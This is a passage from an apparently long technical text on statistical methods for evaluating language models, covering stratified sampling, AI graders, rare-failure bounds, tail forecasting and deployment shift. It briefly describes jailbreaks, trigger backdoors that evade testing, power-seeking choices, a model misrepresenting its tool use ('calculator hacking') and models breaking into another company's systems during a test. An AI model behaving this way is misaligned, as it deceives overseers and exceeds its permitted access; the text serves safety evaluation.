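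That correction is too strict for a developer who only wants a list of possible problems to investigate. They could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged strata that are false alarms. If one in ten is acceptable, they will detect more real weaknesses but spend some time investigating false alarms. The stricter correction is easier to defend for a public claim that a product works worse for a particular group.

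Both corrections require the evaluator to count the tests, which is easy only if the strata were fixed in advance. Suppose the model, which is 80% accurate on every subject, gets 34 out of 50 questions right on contract law. If the evaluator had named contract law beforehand, the chance of a score that low would be about 3%. If the evaluator looked at 20 subjects and picked the worst, the chance of at least one score of 34 or lower would be 47%. A program that searched 1,000 possible strata of that size would find about 31 with such scores. The same score is therefore much weaker evidence of a weakness when it comes from a search.

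The evaluator can search half of the items and test any findings on the other half. The test is valid as long as related items, such as questions on one passage, stay in the same half. But splitting the items leaves half as many cases for each purpose, and a narrow stratum may have almost none for testing.

Fixing strata in advance protects against chance findings, but the strata may still divide the test cases poorly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and how hard the questions were for 22 language models. "Hard" and "easy" strata based on the writers' labels would not have differed much in difficulty for the models.

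### Where to spend the cases

Evaluators with a fixed budget can choose how many cases to take from each stratum. Using the earlier notation, with wₖ for a stratum's weight, and writing σₖ for the standard deviation of its marks, the variance of the aggregate score is

Σₖ wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ

For a fixed total number of cases, this is smallest when nₖ is proportional to wₖσₖ. The rule gives more cases to strata with larger weights and to strata with more variable results. For cases marked right or wrong, σₖ is √(aₖ(1 − aₖ)), which is largest at an accuracy of 50%.

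Suppose that routine questions carry 90% of the weight and safety-critical ones 10%, and that a model's accuracies are 90% and 50%. The evaluator can afford 1,000 cases:

| Allocation (routine, safety-critical) | SE of total | SE, routine | SE, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weight (900, 100) | 1.03 points | 1.0 points | 5.0 points |
| By weight × standard deviation (844, 156) | 1.01 points | 1.0 points | 4.0 points |
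| Equal (500, 500) | 1.23 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

The "optimal" allocation barely improves the precision of the total score. An equal split makes the total slightly less precise but cuts the error on safety-critical questions by more than half compared with allocating by weight. The "optimal" allocation is optimal only for the total, so an evaluator who intends to publish results for each stratum should first decide how precise each one has to be. To calculate it, the evaluator also needs to know the weights and have rough estimates of the standard deviations, for instance from a pilot test.

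The rule is more useful when people have to grade the answers. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines a few human grades with many from an AI grader, which is cheap but may be biased. In its simplest form, the method corrects the AI grader's average by the average difference between human and AI grades on answers both graded.

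Suppose an AI grader accepts 85% of 10,000 answers. On another 300 answers, it accepts 84% and human graders accept 78%, so the corrected estimate is 85% minus the 6-point difference, or 79%. If the AI and human graders disagree on 30 of the 300 answers, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 points using the 300 human grades alone. Without the AI grader, the evaluator would need more than 500 human grades to reach the same precision.

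The AI grader may be too generous on open-ended questions and too strict on factual ones, so Fisch and colleagues calculate a separate correction for each stratum and take a weighted sum of the results. They also adjust how heavily each stratum relies on the AI grader and assign more human graders to strata where its errors vary most. Gains can come from choosing more carefully which answers to grade or from combining the grades better. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) makes this distinction in its subtitle.

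The paper tests the method on 2,727 summaries from the Seahorse data set. It reports that 300 human grades combined with the AI grader gave about as much certainty as 600 human grades alone. But it also reports that stratification increased the reduction in interval width from 10% to 20% on this data set. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take only about 1.6 times as many grades, so the factor of two may not be typical.

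This doesn't mean that each stratum needs only half as many human grades. Fisch and colleagues calculated intervals for the overall average, and they formed their ten strata from the AI grader's scores instead of from subskills. Their guarantee of correct coverage holds only for large samples. An evaluator could apply the correction within a subskill, but would need enough human grades to estimate the AI grader's bias on that subskill.

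### Comparing two models on the same items

In a paired comparison, two models answer the same questions. If both have the same standard error and their marks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their scores is

2 SE² × (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance compared with testing the models on separate random sets of questions. For two models that are both right 80% of the time, it corresponds to these shares of the questions:

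| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 72% | 8% |
| Model A wrong | 8% | 12% |

The models get the same mark on 84% of the questions, so only the other 16% can show a difference between them. Detecting a 5-point difference when accuracy is near 80% would take about 500 shared questions, rather than 1,000 separate questions for each model. In a stratum of 50 questions, using the same questions for both models lowers the standard error of the difference from 8.0 points to 5.7, which is still too large to detect a small gap.

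Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. In his example, two models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, so a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. But by his formula, pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, and the test needs only about 727. Scores that can only be 0 or 1 vary more. With the same correlation and accuracies near 80%, a test would need about 1,400 questions to detect the same difference, so his rule of thumb that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 is too low for that case.

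Pairing assumes that both models answered the same questions under the same conditions, and it requires their results on each question, not just their published totals. If the models tend to fail on different questions, their results may be uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and pairing won't help. The normal approximation is again unreliable in small strata, where Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the paired comparison.

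Pairing usually can't help compare one model's performance on two subskills, because each subskill has its own questions. Translations are an exception. MGSM, a mathematics test, has the same 250 questions in each of ten languages, so an evaluator can subtract a model's mark on the Swahili version of each question from its mark on the German version. Clustering makes this comparison between languages more precise, even though it makes the overall score less precise.

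### Borrowing data from other strata

If a stratum is too small to give a reliable score, evaluators can use results from the others. Partial pooling moves each stratum's score towards the average of all strata. In its simplest form, the estimate for stratum k is

μ + B(zₖ − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here zₖ is the stratum's observed score, μ is the average and σ is now the standard error of zₖ. The strata's true accuracies vary around μ with standard deviation τ. If τ is 5 points and σ is 5.7, B is 25/(25 + 32), or 0.44. A stratum that scores 69% when the average is 80% gets an estimate of about 75%. If the assumptions hold, the typical error falls from 5.7 points to 3.7.

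The evaluator has to estimate τ from the data by subtracting the variance expected by chance from the observed variance between strata. With only five or six strata, that estimate is unreliable. If the scores happen to vary no more than expected by chance, the estimate of τ is zero and every stratum's estimated score is the average.

Evaluators can adjust each stratum's estimate towards the results of similar strata instead of towards one average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) gives the example of using a language model's results on sports to help estimate its accuracy on questions about running. The approach combines the prediction from sports with the results on running itself, and weights the two separately for each topic.

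Herlihy and colleagues used a similar method for groups of people. Their regression predicts a group's score from its race, age, gender and medical history, and includes a separate term for each group so that its estimate can depart from that prediction if the data are strong enough. To test it, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drew samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the true values. For groups of 25 or fewer, the regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, and simple partial pooling did about as well as the regression. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Herlihy and colleagues tried the regression on only two kinds of data, and they advise further checks before using it in a very different setting.

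Keller and colleagues apply a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. Across 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about how abilities and difficulties vary, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

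Partial pooling assumes that no stratum is completely unlike the rest, and this is the assumption that matters most for safety. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 50% on questions about drug doses and close to 80% everywhere else. If it gets 25 of the 50 dose questions right, its raw score of 50% is correct. With the same B of 0.44, partial pooling would raise that score to 67%, because the method treats a true accuracy 30 points below the average, or six times τ, as practically impossible. Estimating τ from data that include the dose questions would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

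Pooling is most likely to hide poor performance in small groups. For the six Hispanic women over 80, a score near 80% would have a standard error of 16 points, and B would be 0.09, so more than nine-tenths of their estimate would come from other patients. If the system served them far worse than anyone else, their pooled score would hardly show it. Evaluators who publish pooled estimates should therefore print each group's raw score and number of cases beside them, and collect more cases wherever the raw score is alarming.

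## Estimating rare, high-stakes behaviours

A raw score gives cause for alarm only if the test has caught a failure. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 1,000 test questions without recommending a fatal dose. Its observed failure rate is zero, but that doesn't show it will never recommend one. The 1,000 answers do rule out a high failure rate, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still be.

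### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

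p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% for 1,000 clean answers. If people ask the chatbot 100 million questions, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 fatal recommendations. The true number might also be zero, and the test result is consistent with both.

Bounding a behaviour's rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials in which the behaviour never occurs. If the evaluator claims that bound for each of 20 strata, every stratum needs its own 3 million trials, or 60 million in total. Spreading 3 million trials evenly over the 20 strata would give each a weaker bound of 20 in a million.

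The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Even if the grader misses none, a single observed failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. When there are no observed failures, further analysis of the results can't reveal more about the rate. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, once a behaviour is much rarer than 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

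### Testing where failures are likely

Stratifying can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to find a rare failure if the evaluator knows which stratum it occurs in. Suppose that the chatbot recommends a fatal dose in 1 of every 10,000 questions, but only when the question involves converting units, as 1% of questions do. The failure rate within that stratum is 1 in 100. The evaluator would then need about 300 questions from the stratum to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, compared with about 30,000 drawn at random from all questions.

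The saving depends on guessing the stratum correctly. Throughout the following table, the chosen stratum contains 1% of the questions and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Share of all failures that fall in the chosen stratum | Failure rate there | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 300 tests find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 600 | 78% |
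| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough | 0% |

The evaluator gains nothing by choosing the stratum if it contains 1% of the failures, because it is then no riskier than any other. If it contains none, random testing would have been better. After 300 clean results, the evaluator can't tell whether the chatbot is safe or the guess about where it fails was wrong.

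Evaluators can guard against missing failures outside the stratum by testing there too. Suppose they ask the chatbot 5,000 unit-conversion questions and 5,000 other questions, and find 50 failures in the first group and none in the second. If unit conversions make up 1% of real questions, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0%, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that figure. But by the rule of three, the other questions could still have a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000, six times the estimated overall rate. Targeted testing reduces the number of questions needed to measure the known failure, but ruling out unknown failures elsewhere takes as many as before.

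### Letting a program find the stratum

Evaluators often don't know which cases are risky. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for them. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They turned nine grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates and varied the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. The program first samples versions at random, then samples more heavily from the names and numbers in the versions a model got wrong, and repeats this ten times.

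This overrepresents the hard versions, so the team corrects for it by importance sampling. If the program draws a version 50 times as often as random sampling would, a failure on that version counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Between 10% and 50% of the final draws follow the original random distribution, so that the program never completely ignores any version.

The approach works because the models' mistakes were concentrated. In one template, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B involved a recipe with exactly one cup of water, where the model made an unnecessary unit conversion.

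The program's largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed 156 times as many trials to get equally precise results. The gain was less than 20-fold for every other combination of model and template. There was almost no gain on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were spread widely.

Each "answer" in the study is a majority vote over several responses to the same problem, which removes occasional mistakes and leaves the ones a model makes consistently. The 156-fold gain came from votes over 16 responses, and it almost disappeared on the same template with votes over four. Most people ask a question only once, so they also get the occasional mistakes that voting removes.

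Kim and colleagues could distinguish models that would look equal on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. On a test of 1,000 such problems, each model would be expected to make less than one error on average. Most of the paper's precise estimates are for failure rates between 0.01% and a few per cent, well above the one in 100,000 in its title.

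Where a model never failed in a million votes, the reported upper limit on its failure rate is 5.3 in a million. This limit comes from the rule of three with a stricter standard, a 99% interval that allows a 0.5% chance of error at each end, and −ln 0.005 is 5.3. However, the votes were drawn from a stored pool of 16 to 40 responses per problem. A million votes from that pool contain less independent evidence than a million new ones, so the limit is probably too low.

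A more serious obstacle for safety testing is that the program needs failures to learn from. If the early rounds contain none, it continues to draw at random, so it would not help anyone find the first example of a one-in-a-billion behaviour.

### Rare questions and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few questions can cause it, or because the questions that can cause it seldom do. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Let p(x) be the probability that question x produces the failure. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over all the questions people ask, and two models can have the same average even if their failures are spread very differently across questions.

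Suppose Model C always fails on 1 question in 10,000 and never on the others, while Model D has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every question. An evaluator who asks 30,000 different questions once each has a 95% chance of finding a failure in either model. If the evaluator instead asks 100 questions 300 times each, the chance is still 95% for Model D but only 1% for Model C. Asking new questions is therefore better than repeating old ones for estimating the overall rate. Repeating questions is useful for testing whether a persistent user could get something dangerous out of the model, such as instructions for a weapon.

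Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they compared one answer made of the model's most likely words with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
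|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Qwen look almost equally safe when each request is tried once, but an attacker who keeps retrying would succeed on more than twice as many requests with Qwen as with Phi-4.

An AI grader decided which answers were harmful, and over so many tries even rare grading errors can inflate the results. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, because even if all of those reports were mistakes, it would have wrongly flagged only about 1 answer in 50,000. But its error rate might differ for other models, so people should read a sample of the rare answers it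 flags.

Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 answers per request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model. They make this version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

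Harmless-looking rewrites of a request sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

### Forecasting from the worst questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine the two kinds of rarity. They use the small chance of failure on each test question to forecast what will happen over many more questions. Their method has five steps:

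1. Take a sample of questions, perhaps 1,000, and estimate the chance that each produces the behaviour. They call this chance the elicitation probability. It can be the share of many sampled answers that show the behaviour, or the probability that the model assigns to one particular dangerous answer.
2. Sort the questions by this probability. The highest value in 1,000 questions is a rough estimate of the level that 1 question in 1,000 exceeds, the tenth highest of the level that 1 in 100 exceeds, and so on.
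3. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the probabilities near 0 and 1.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed each score on the other axis.
5. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the pattern is the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line in step 4 approximately straight, so −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

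Suppose 1 question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by about two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.1 for 1 question in 10,000, and once more gives 2.0 for 1 in 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. In a set of 100,000 questions, we would expect the worst one to produce the behaviour in roughly one attempt in eight, though no question in the test did so in more than about one attempt in a hundred.

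Small measurement errors at the start of the line grow as it is extended. If the evaluator had measured 0.5% instead of 1% for the top question in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be 4%. A measurement of 2% would give a forecast of 29%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude tuned for helpfulness write 100,000 requests. They then forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000, using four Claude models. For comparison, they fitted a single bell curve to all the scores, which extrapolates from ordinary questions instead of the worst ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

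| What they forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst question | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of questions above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 questions) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Forecasts of the worst question's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so an average error of 50 implies that some of the others were far off. The errors stayed below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference matters because a developer who relies on an underestimate might release an unsafe model.

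These results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst question were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether any question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

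They also tested whether different system prompts, the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, would lead the model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the sample had made the power-seeking answer the more likely one.

### What the extrapolation assumes

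The method assumes that the questions a model receives in use are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the test questions. Neither assumption holds for attackers. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, may post it online, and thousands of people will then copy it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that their study did not cover changes in the questions between testing and use.

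The tail also has to be regular: the worst questions in a large set must follow the trend among the worst questions in a small one. Suppose a model leaks a password always and only when a question contains a certain phrase, which happens in 1 question out of 50,000. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case every elicitation probability in the sample would be zero and there would be no trend to extrapolate. But 100,000 questions in use would have an 86% chance of including it. A developer who had secretly trained a model to misbehave on a trigger could create this pattern.

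Their experiments also extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones would take six. The researchers expect the line to continue, but checking this directly would be expensive because it would take a billion questions.

### Reaching rare behaviours in stages

If a behaviour has degrees, an evaluator can approach the extreme in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to study answers that run to 20,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of a word) and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both waste computing power and money, though neither is dangerous in itself.

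The tool RareTrap starts from a precisely defined distribution of prompts. For each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers and uses a small surrogate language model's vocabulary to turn them into 40 tokens of text. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then generates 900 more prompts by making small random changes to these, rejecting any whose answers are shorter than the cut-off for the top 100. The new set represents the top tenth of the distribution. Repeating the process gives the top hundredth, the top thousandth, and so on.

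With high reasoning effort, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cut-offs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At the last stage, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. RareTrap used 3,700 prompts to make this estimate, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 with very high reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

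The estimates depended heavily on the choice of prompts. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, changing the surrogate moved the estimate from 0.9% to 54.5%. Estimates also varied between models, ranging from 0.13% to 100% across the ten open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) with the same surrogate. Eshra and colleagues stress that the probabilities describe a model together with a distribution of prompts, not how often the behaviour happens in practice. Real users don't send chatbots 40 randomly chosen tokens. Developers can still use the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, but a different surrogate may change the result.

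The team checked four configurations against direct sampling and found good agreement. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, where checking the result by direct sampling would be impractical. Many of the behaviours were not rare under these prompts. In 16 of 40 evaluations of open-weight models, at least 10% of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour.

Unlike answer length, which can increase gradually, a yes-or-no behaviour such as deleting a file may have no partial failures for evaluators to build on, so they need another way to produce examples. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods. They sampled 50 million responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 real user prompts, and labelled the resulting billion responses for simple features such as swearing or a Chinese character appearing suddenly. From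 these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and feature, with probabilities ranging from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

A method passes if at least 10% of its responses show the feature. Its score then depends on how closely those responses match the ones the original model would have written. Instructions to swear can easily produce swearing, but it may differ from the swearing in the model's rare spontaneous lapses. If the artificial examples are unlike the real ones, importance sampling also estimates the probability of the real ones less accurately.

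No method was both faithful and usable with few responses. Prompting and the changes Angell and colleagues made to activations stopped improving after about 100,000 responses. Training the model on genuine examples continued to help, but it caught up with the other two methods only after about a million responses. Most of those went into finding the examples, because a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 responses on average to produce one example. Letting the original model finish a response that the altered version had begun made every method Angell and colleagues tried it on more faithful.

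Swearing is easy to detect and request. Xun and colleagues also tested responses that directly encourage suicide, which the small model produced about twice in 10,000 attempts at one prompt. Telling the model to encourage suicide failed to reach the 10% threshold in every run. The methods did worse on the behaviour evaluators would most want to study, though the experiment covered only two behaviours.

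### Checking forecasts against real use

Most of these experiments use artificial prompts, so nobody can compare the results with what happens after a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, with names and other identifying details removed. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using tools. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models.

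The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, covers fewer categories. In those categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 7 of 13 such changes, while the simulation correctly predicted 12.

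A model can have no failures on a test and still produce extremist content in real use. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the usual test for this content, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would have a higher rate than GPT-5.2, but only 1.3 per 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real system, which they consider fixable.

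They also audited the conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. This takes more data than the rule of three suggests, because an auditor may overlook a strange reply that occurs once. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten unlisted kinds. To be 95% sure of catching them all, they needed each kind to be common enough to occur 20 times on average, so the bound is 20/n instead of 3/n. With about 700,000 replies, the bound is roughly 3 in 100,000. The audit of GPT-5.4 found nothing new, but a misbehaviour just below this limit would still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

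A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as in the unit-conversion example. They add that this would not help with dangers from a new model's new abilities, because old conversations may never require those abilities.

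### Weighting failures by harm

A failure rate counts all failures equally, regardless of the harm they do. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates reliability from safety because frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable without making it dangerous. Average harm per use, which weights each failure by the harm it does, accounts for this difference and is simple to calculate, but it is extremely unstable.

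Suppose that a system makes a trivial error in 1% of uses, with a harm of 1 unit, and a catastrophic one in 1 use per million, with a harm of 1 million units. The average harm is 0.01 + 1, or 1.01 units per use, and the catastrophic errors account for 99% of it. An evaluator who runs 100,000 random tests will get one of these results:

| Catastrophic errors in the test | Probability | Estimated average harm |
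|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | about 0.01 |
| One | 9% | about 10 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | about 20 or more |

No possible estimate is close to 1.01. Nine times out of ten, the estimate is about 100 times too low, and otherwise it is at least ten times too high. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value, the evaluator would need to observe about 100 catastrophic errors, which would take about 100 million tests.

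Knowing which stratum is risky helps here too. If all the catastrophic errors occur in a known 1% of uses, the previous section's allocation rule would put about 99.9% of the tests in that stratum. The evaluator could then expect about ten catastrophic errors in 100,000 tests, and the standard error would be about a third of the true average.

The weights cause a second problem, because people disagree about them by much more than a factor of ten. If one expert puts the harm of a catastrophic error at 100,000 units and another at 10 million, their estimates of average harm will differ almost a hundredfold, even if they agree about every failure rate. It is clearer to treat each level of severity as a stratum and report its number of tests, number of failures and upper bound on the failure rate. Readers can then apply their own weights and see that "no catastrophic failures" is based on 100,000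 tests and is consistent with a rate of up to 30 in a million.

Unequal costs also affect which method of estimation is best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating the chance that tiny language models would produce a particular token, where the true chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One common penalty for an estimate p when the true probability is q is

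q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is awkward because methods that search for rare failures often find none. Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. Like the Brier score, it rewards an honest estimate.

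When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best older one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. They conclude that a cautious auditor might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side, while a team that can't tolerate many false alarms might prefer the less biased one. But a method that overestimates for every model does little to help decide which model is safest, unless it overestimates by a similar factor each time.

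### Is one failure enough?

Many safety teams use red teaming instead of estimating failure rates. People or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, changing their approach until something works. Eshra and colleagues object that this shows where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is. The inputs aren't a random sample, so the rule of three and other confidence intervals don't apply. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking for the wrong kind of input.

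For some decisions, though, one example is enough to act on. An attacker doesn't draw questions at random, so if red-teamers find a wording that reliably gets instructions for a weapon, how often that wording comes up in ordinary questions doesn't matter. A rate may also be unnecessary if the harm is extreme or the fault is easy to fix. Xun and colleagues make a similar point about real incidents, including OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A single occurrence can do harm, and people could decide that it had to stop without knowing how often it happened.

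This reply has limits, because language models choose words at random and almost any answer has some probability. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested gave harmful answers within 10,000 tries. If a single failure were enough to block a release, no model would pass, and the rule would not distinguish Llama-3.2-1B from Olmo. Red-teamers should therefore report how much effort a failure took, since a jailbreak that works on the third attempt is a different problem from one that took experts six weeks and works once in 10,000 tries.

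A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that succeeds, because the model may be robust or the searchers may have lacked time or imagination. It can't replace the 3 million clean trials needed to bound the behaviour's rate at one in a million, and those trials would not show what a skilled attacker could do. A developer worried about both accidents and attacks needs both kinds of test.

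Evaluators can also use a search for failures to choose a stratum, then measure the failure rate there. Suppose red-teamers discover that the medical chatbot sometimes gives fatal advice when a dose is in grains, an old unit of weight. Its operator finds that 1 question in 20,000 mentions grains. The evaluator writes 1,000 new questions of this kind, without copying the ones the red-teamers tuned until they worked, and the chatbot gives fatal advice on 40. The failure rate in the stratum is 4%, so this fault causes about 2 fatal recommendations per million questions. Random testing would have needed about 1.5 million questions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. The estimate covers only this fault, so the chatbot's total rate of fatal advice could be much higher.

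## When the distribution changes between testing and use

The estimate of 2 fatal recommendations per million questions assumes that 1 question in 20,000 mentions grains. If a pharmacy chain with old paper records adopted the chatbot, that share might rise to 1 in 2,000. The fault would then cause 20 fatal recommendations per million questions, even though the chatbot was no worse than before. Test results carry over to use only if the distribution is stable, meaning that the mix of cases is the same in testing and in use, and the system behaves the same way on them.

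### Shares, rates and untested strata

Write wₖ for the share of uses that fall in stratum k, and rₖ for the failure rate there. The overall failure rate in use is

R = Σₖ wₖrₖ

Suppose that 99% of uses are routine and fail 0.1% of the time, while 1% are risky and fail 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.099% + 0.05%, or about 0.15%. It can rise because the shares change, because the rates change, or because people start using the system for something that nobody tested. In this table, each of these changes has the same effect on the total:

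| | Routine uses | Risky uses | Untested uses | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 99%, of which 0.1% fail | 1%, of which 5% fail | none | 0.15% |
| Shares change | 90%, of which 0.1% fail | 10%, of which 5% fail | none | 0.59% |
| Rates change | 99%, of which 0.55% fail | 1%, of which 5% fail | none | 0.59% |
| New stratum appears | 94%, of which 0.1% fail | 1%, of which 5% fail | 5%, of which 9% fail | 0.59% |

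When the shares change, failures become four times as common without any change in the model. An evaluator can predict this by reweighting, which means multiplying the old failure rates by the new shares. Reweighting doesn't work in the other two cases. If the rates change but the shares don't, the prediction is still 0.15% because it is based on the old rates. If a new stratum appears, there is no failure rate to multiply by its share. The evaluator can say only that the overall rate is between 0.14%, if none of the untested uses fail, and 5.14%, if all of them do.

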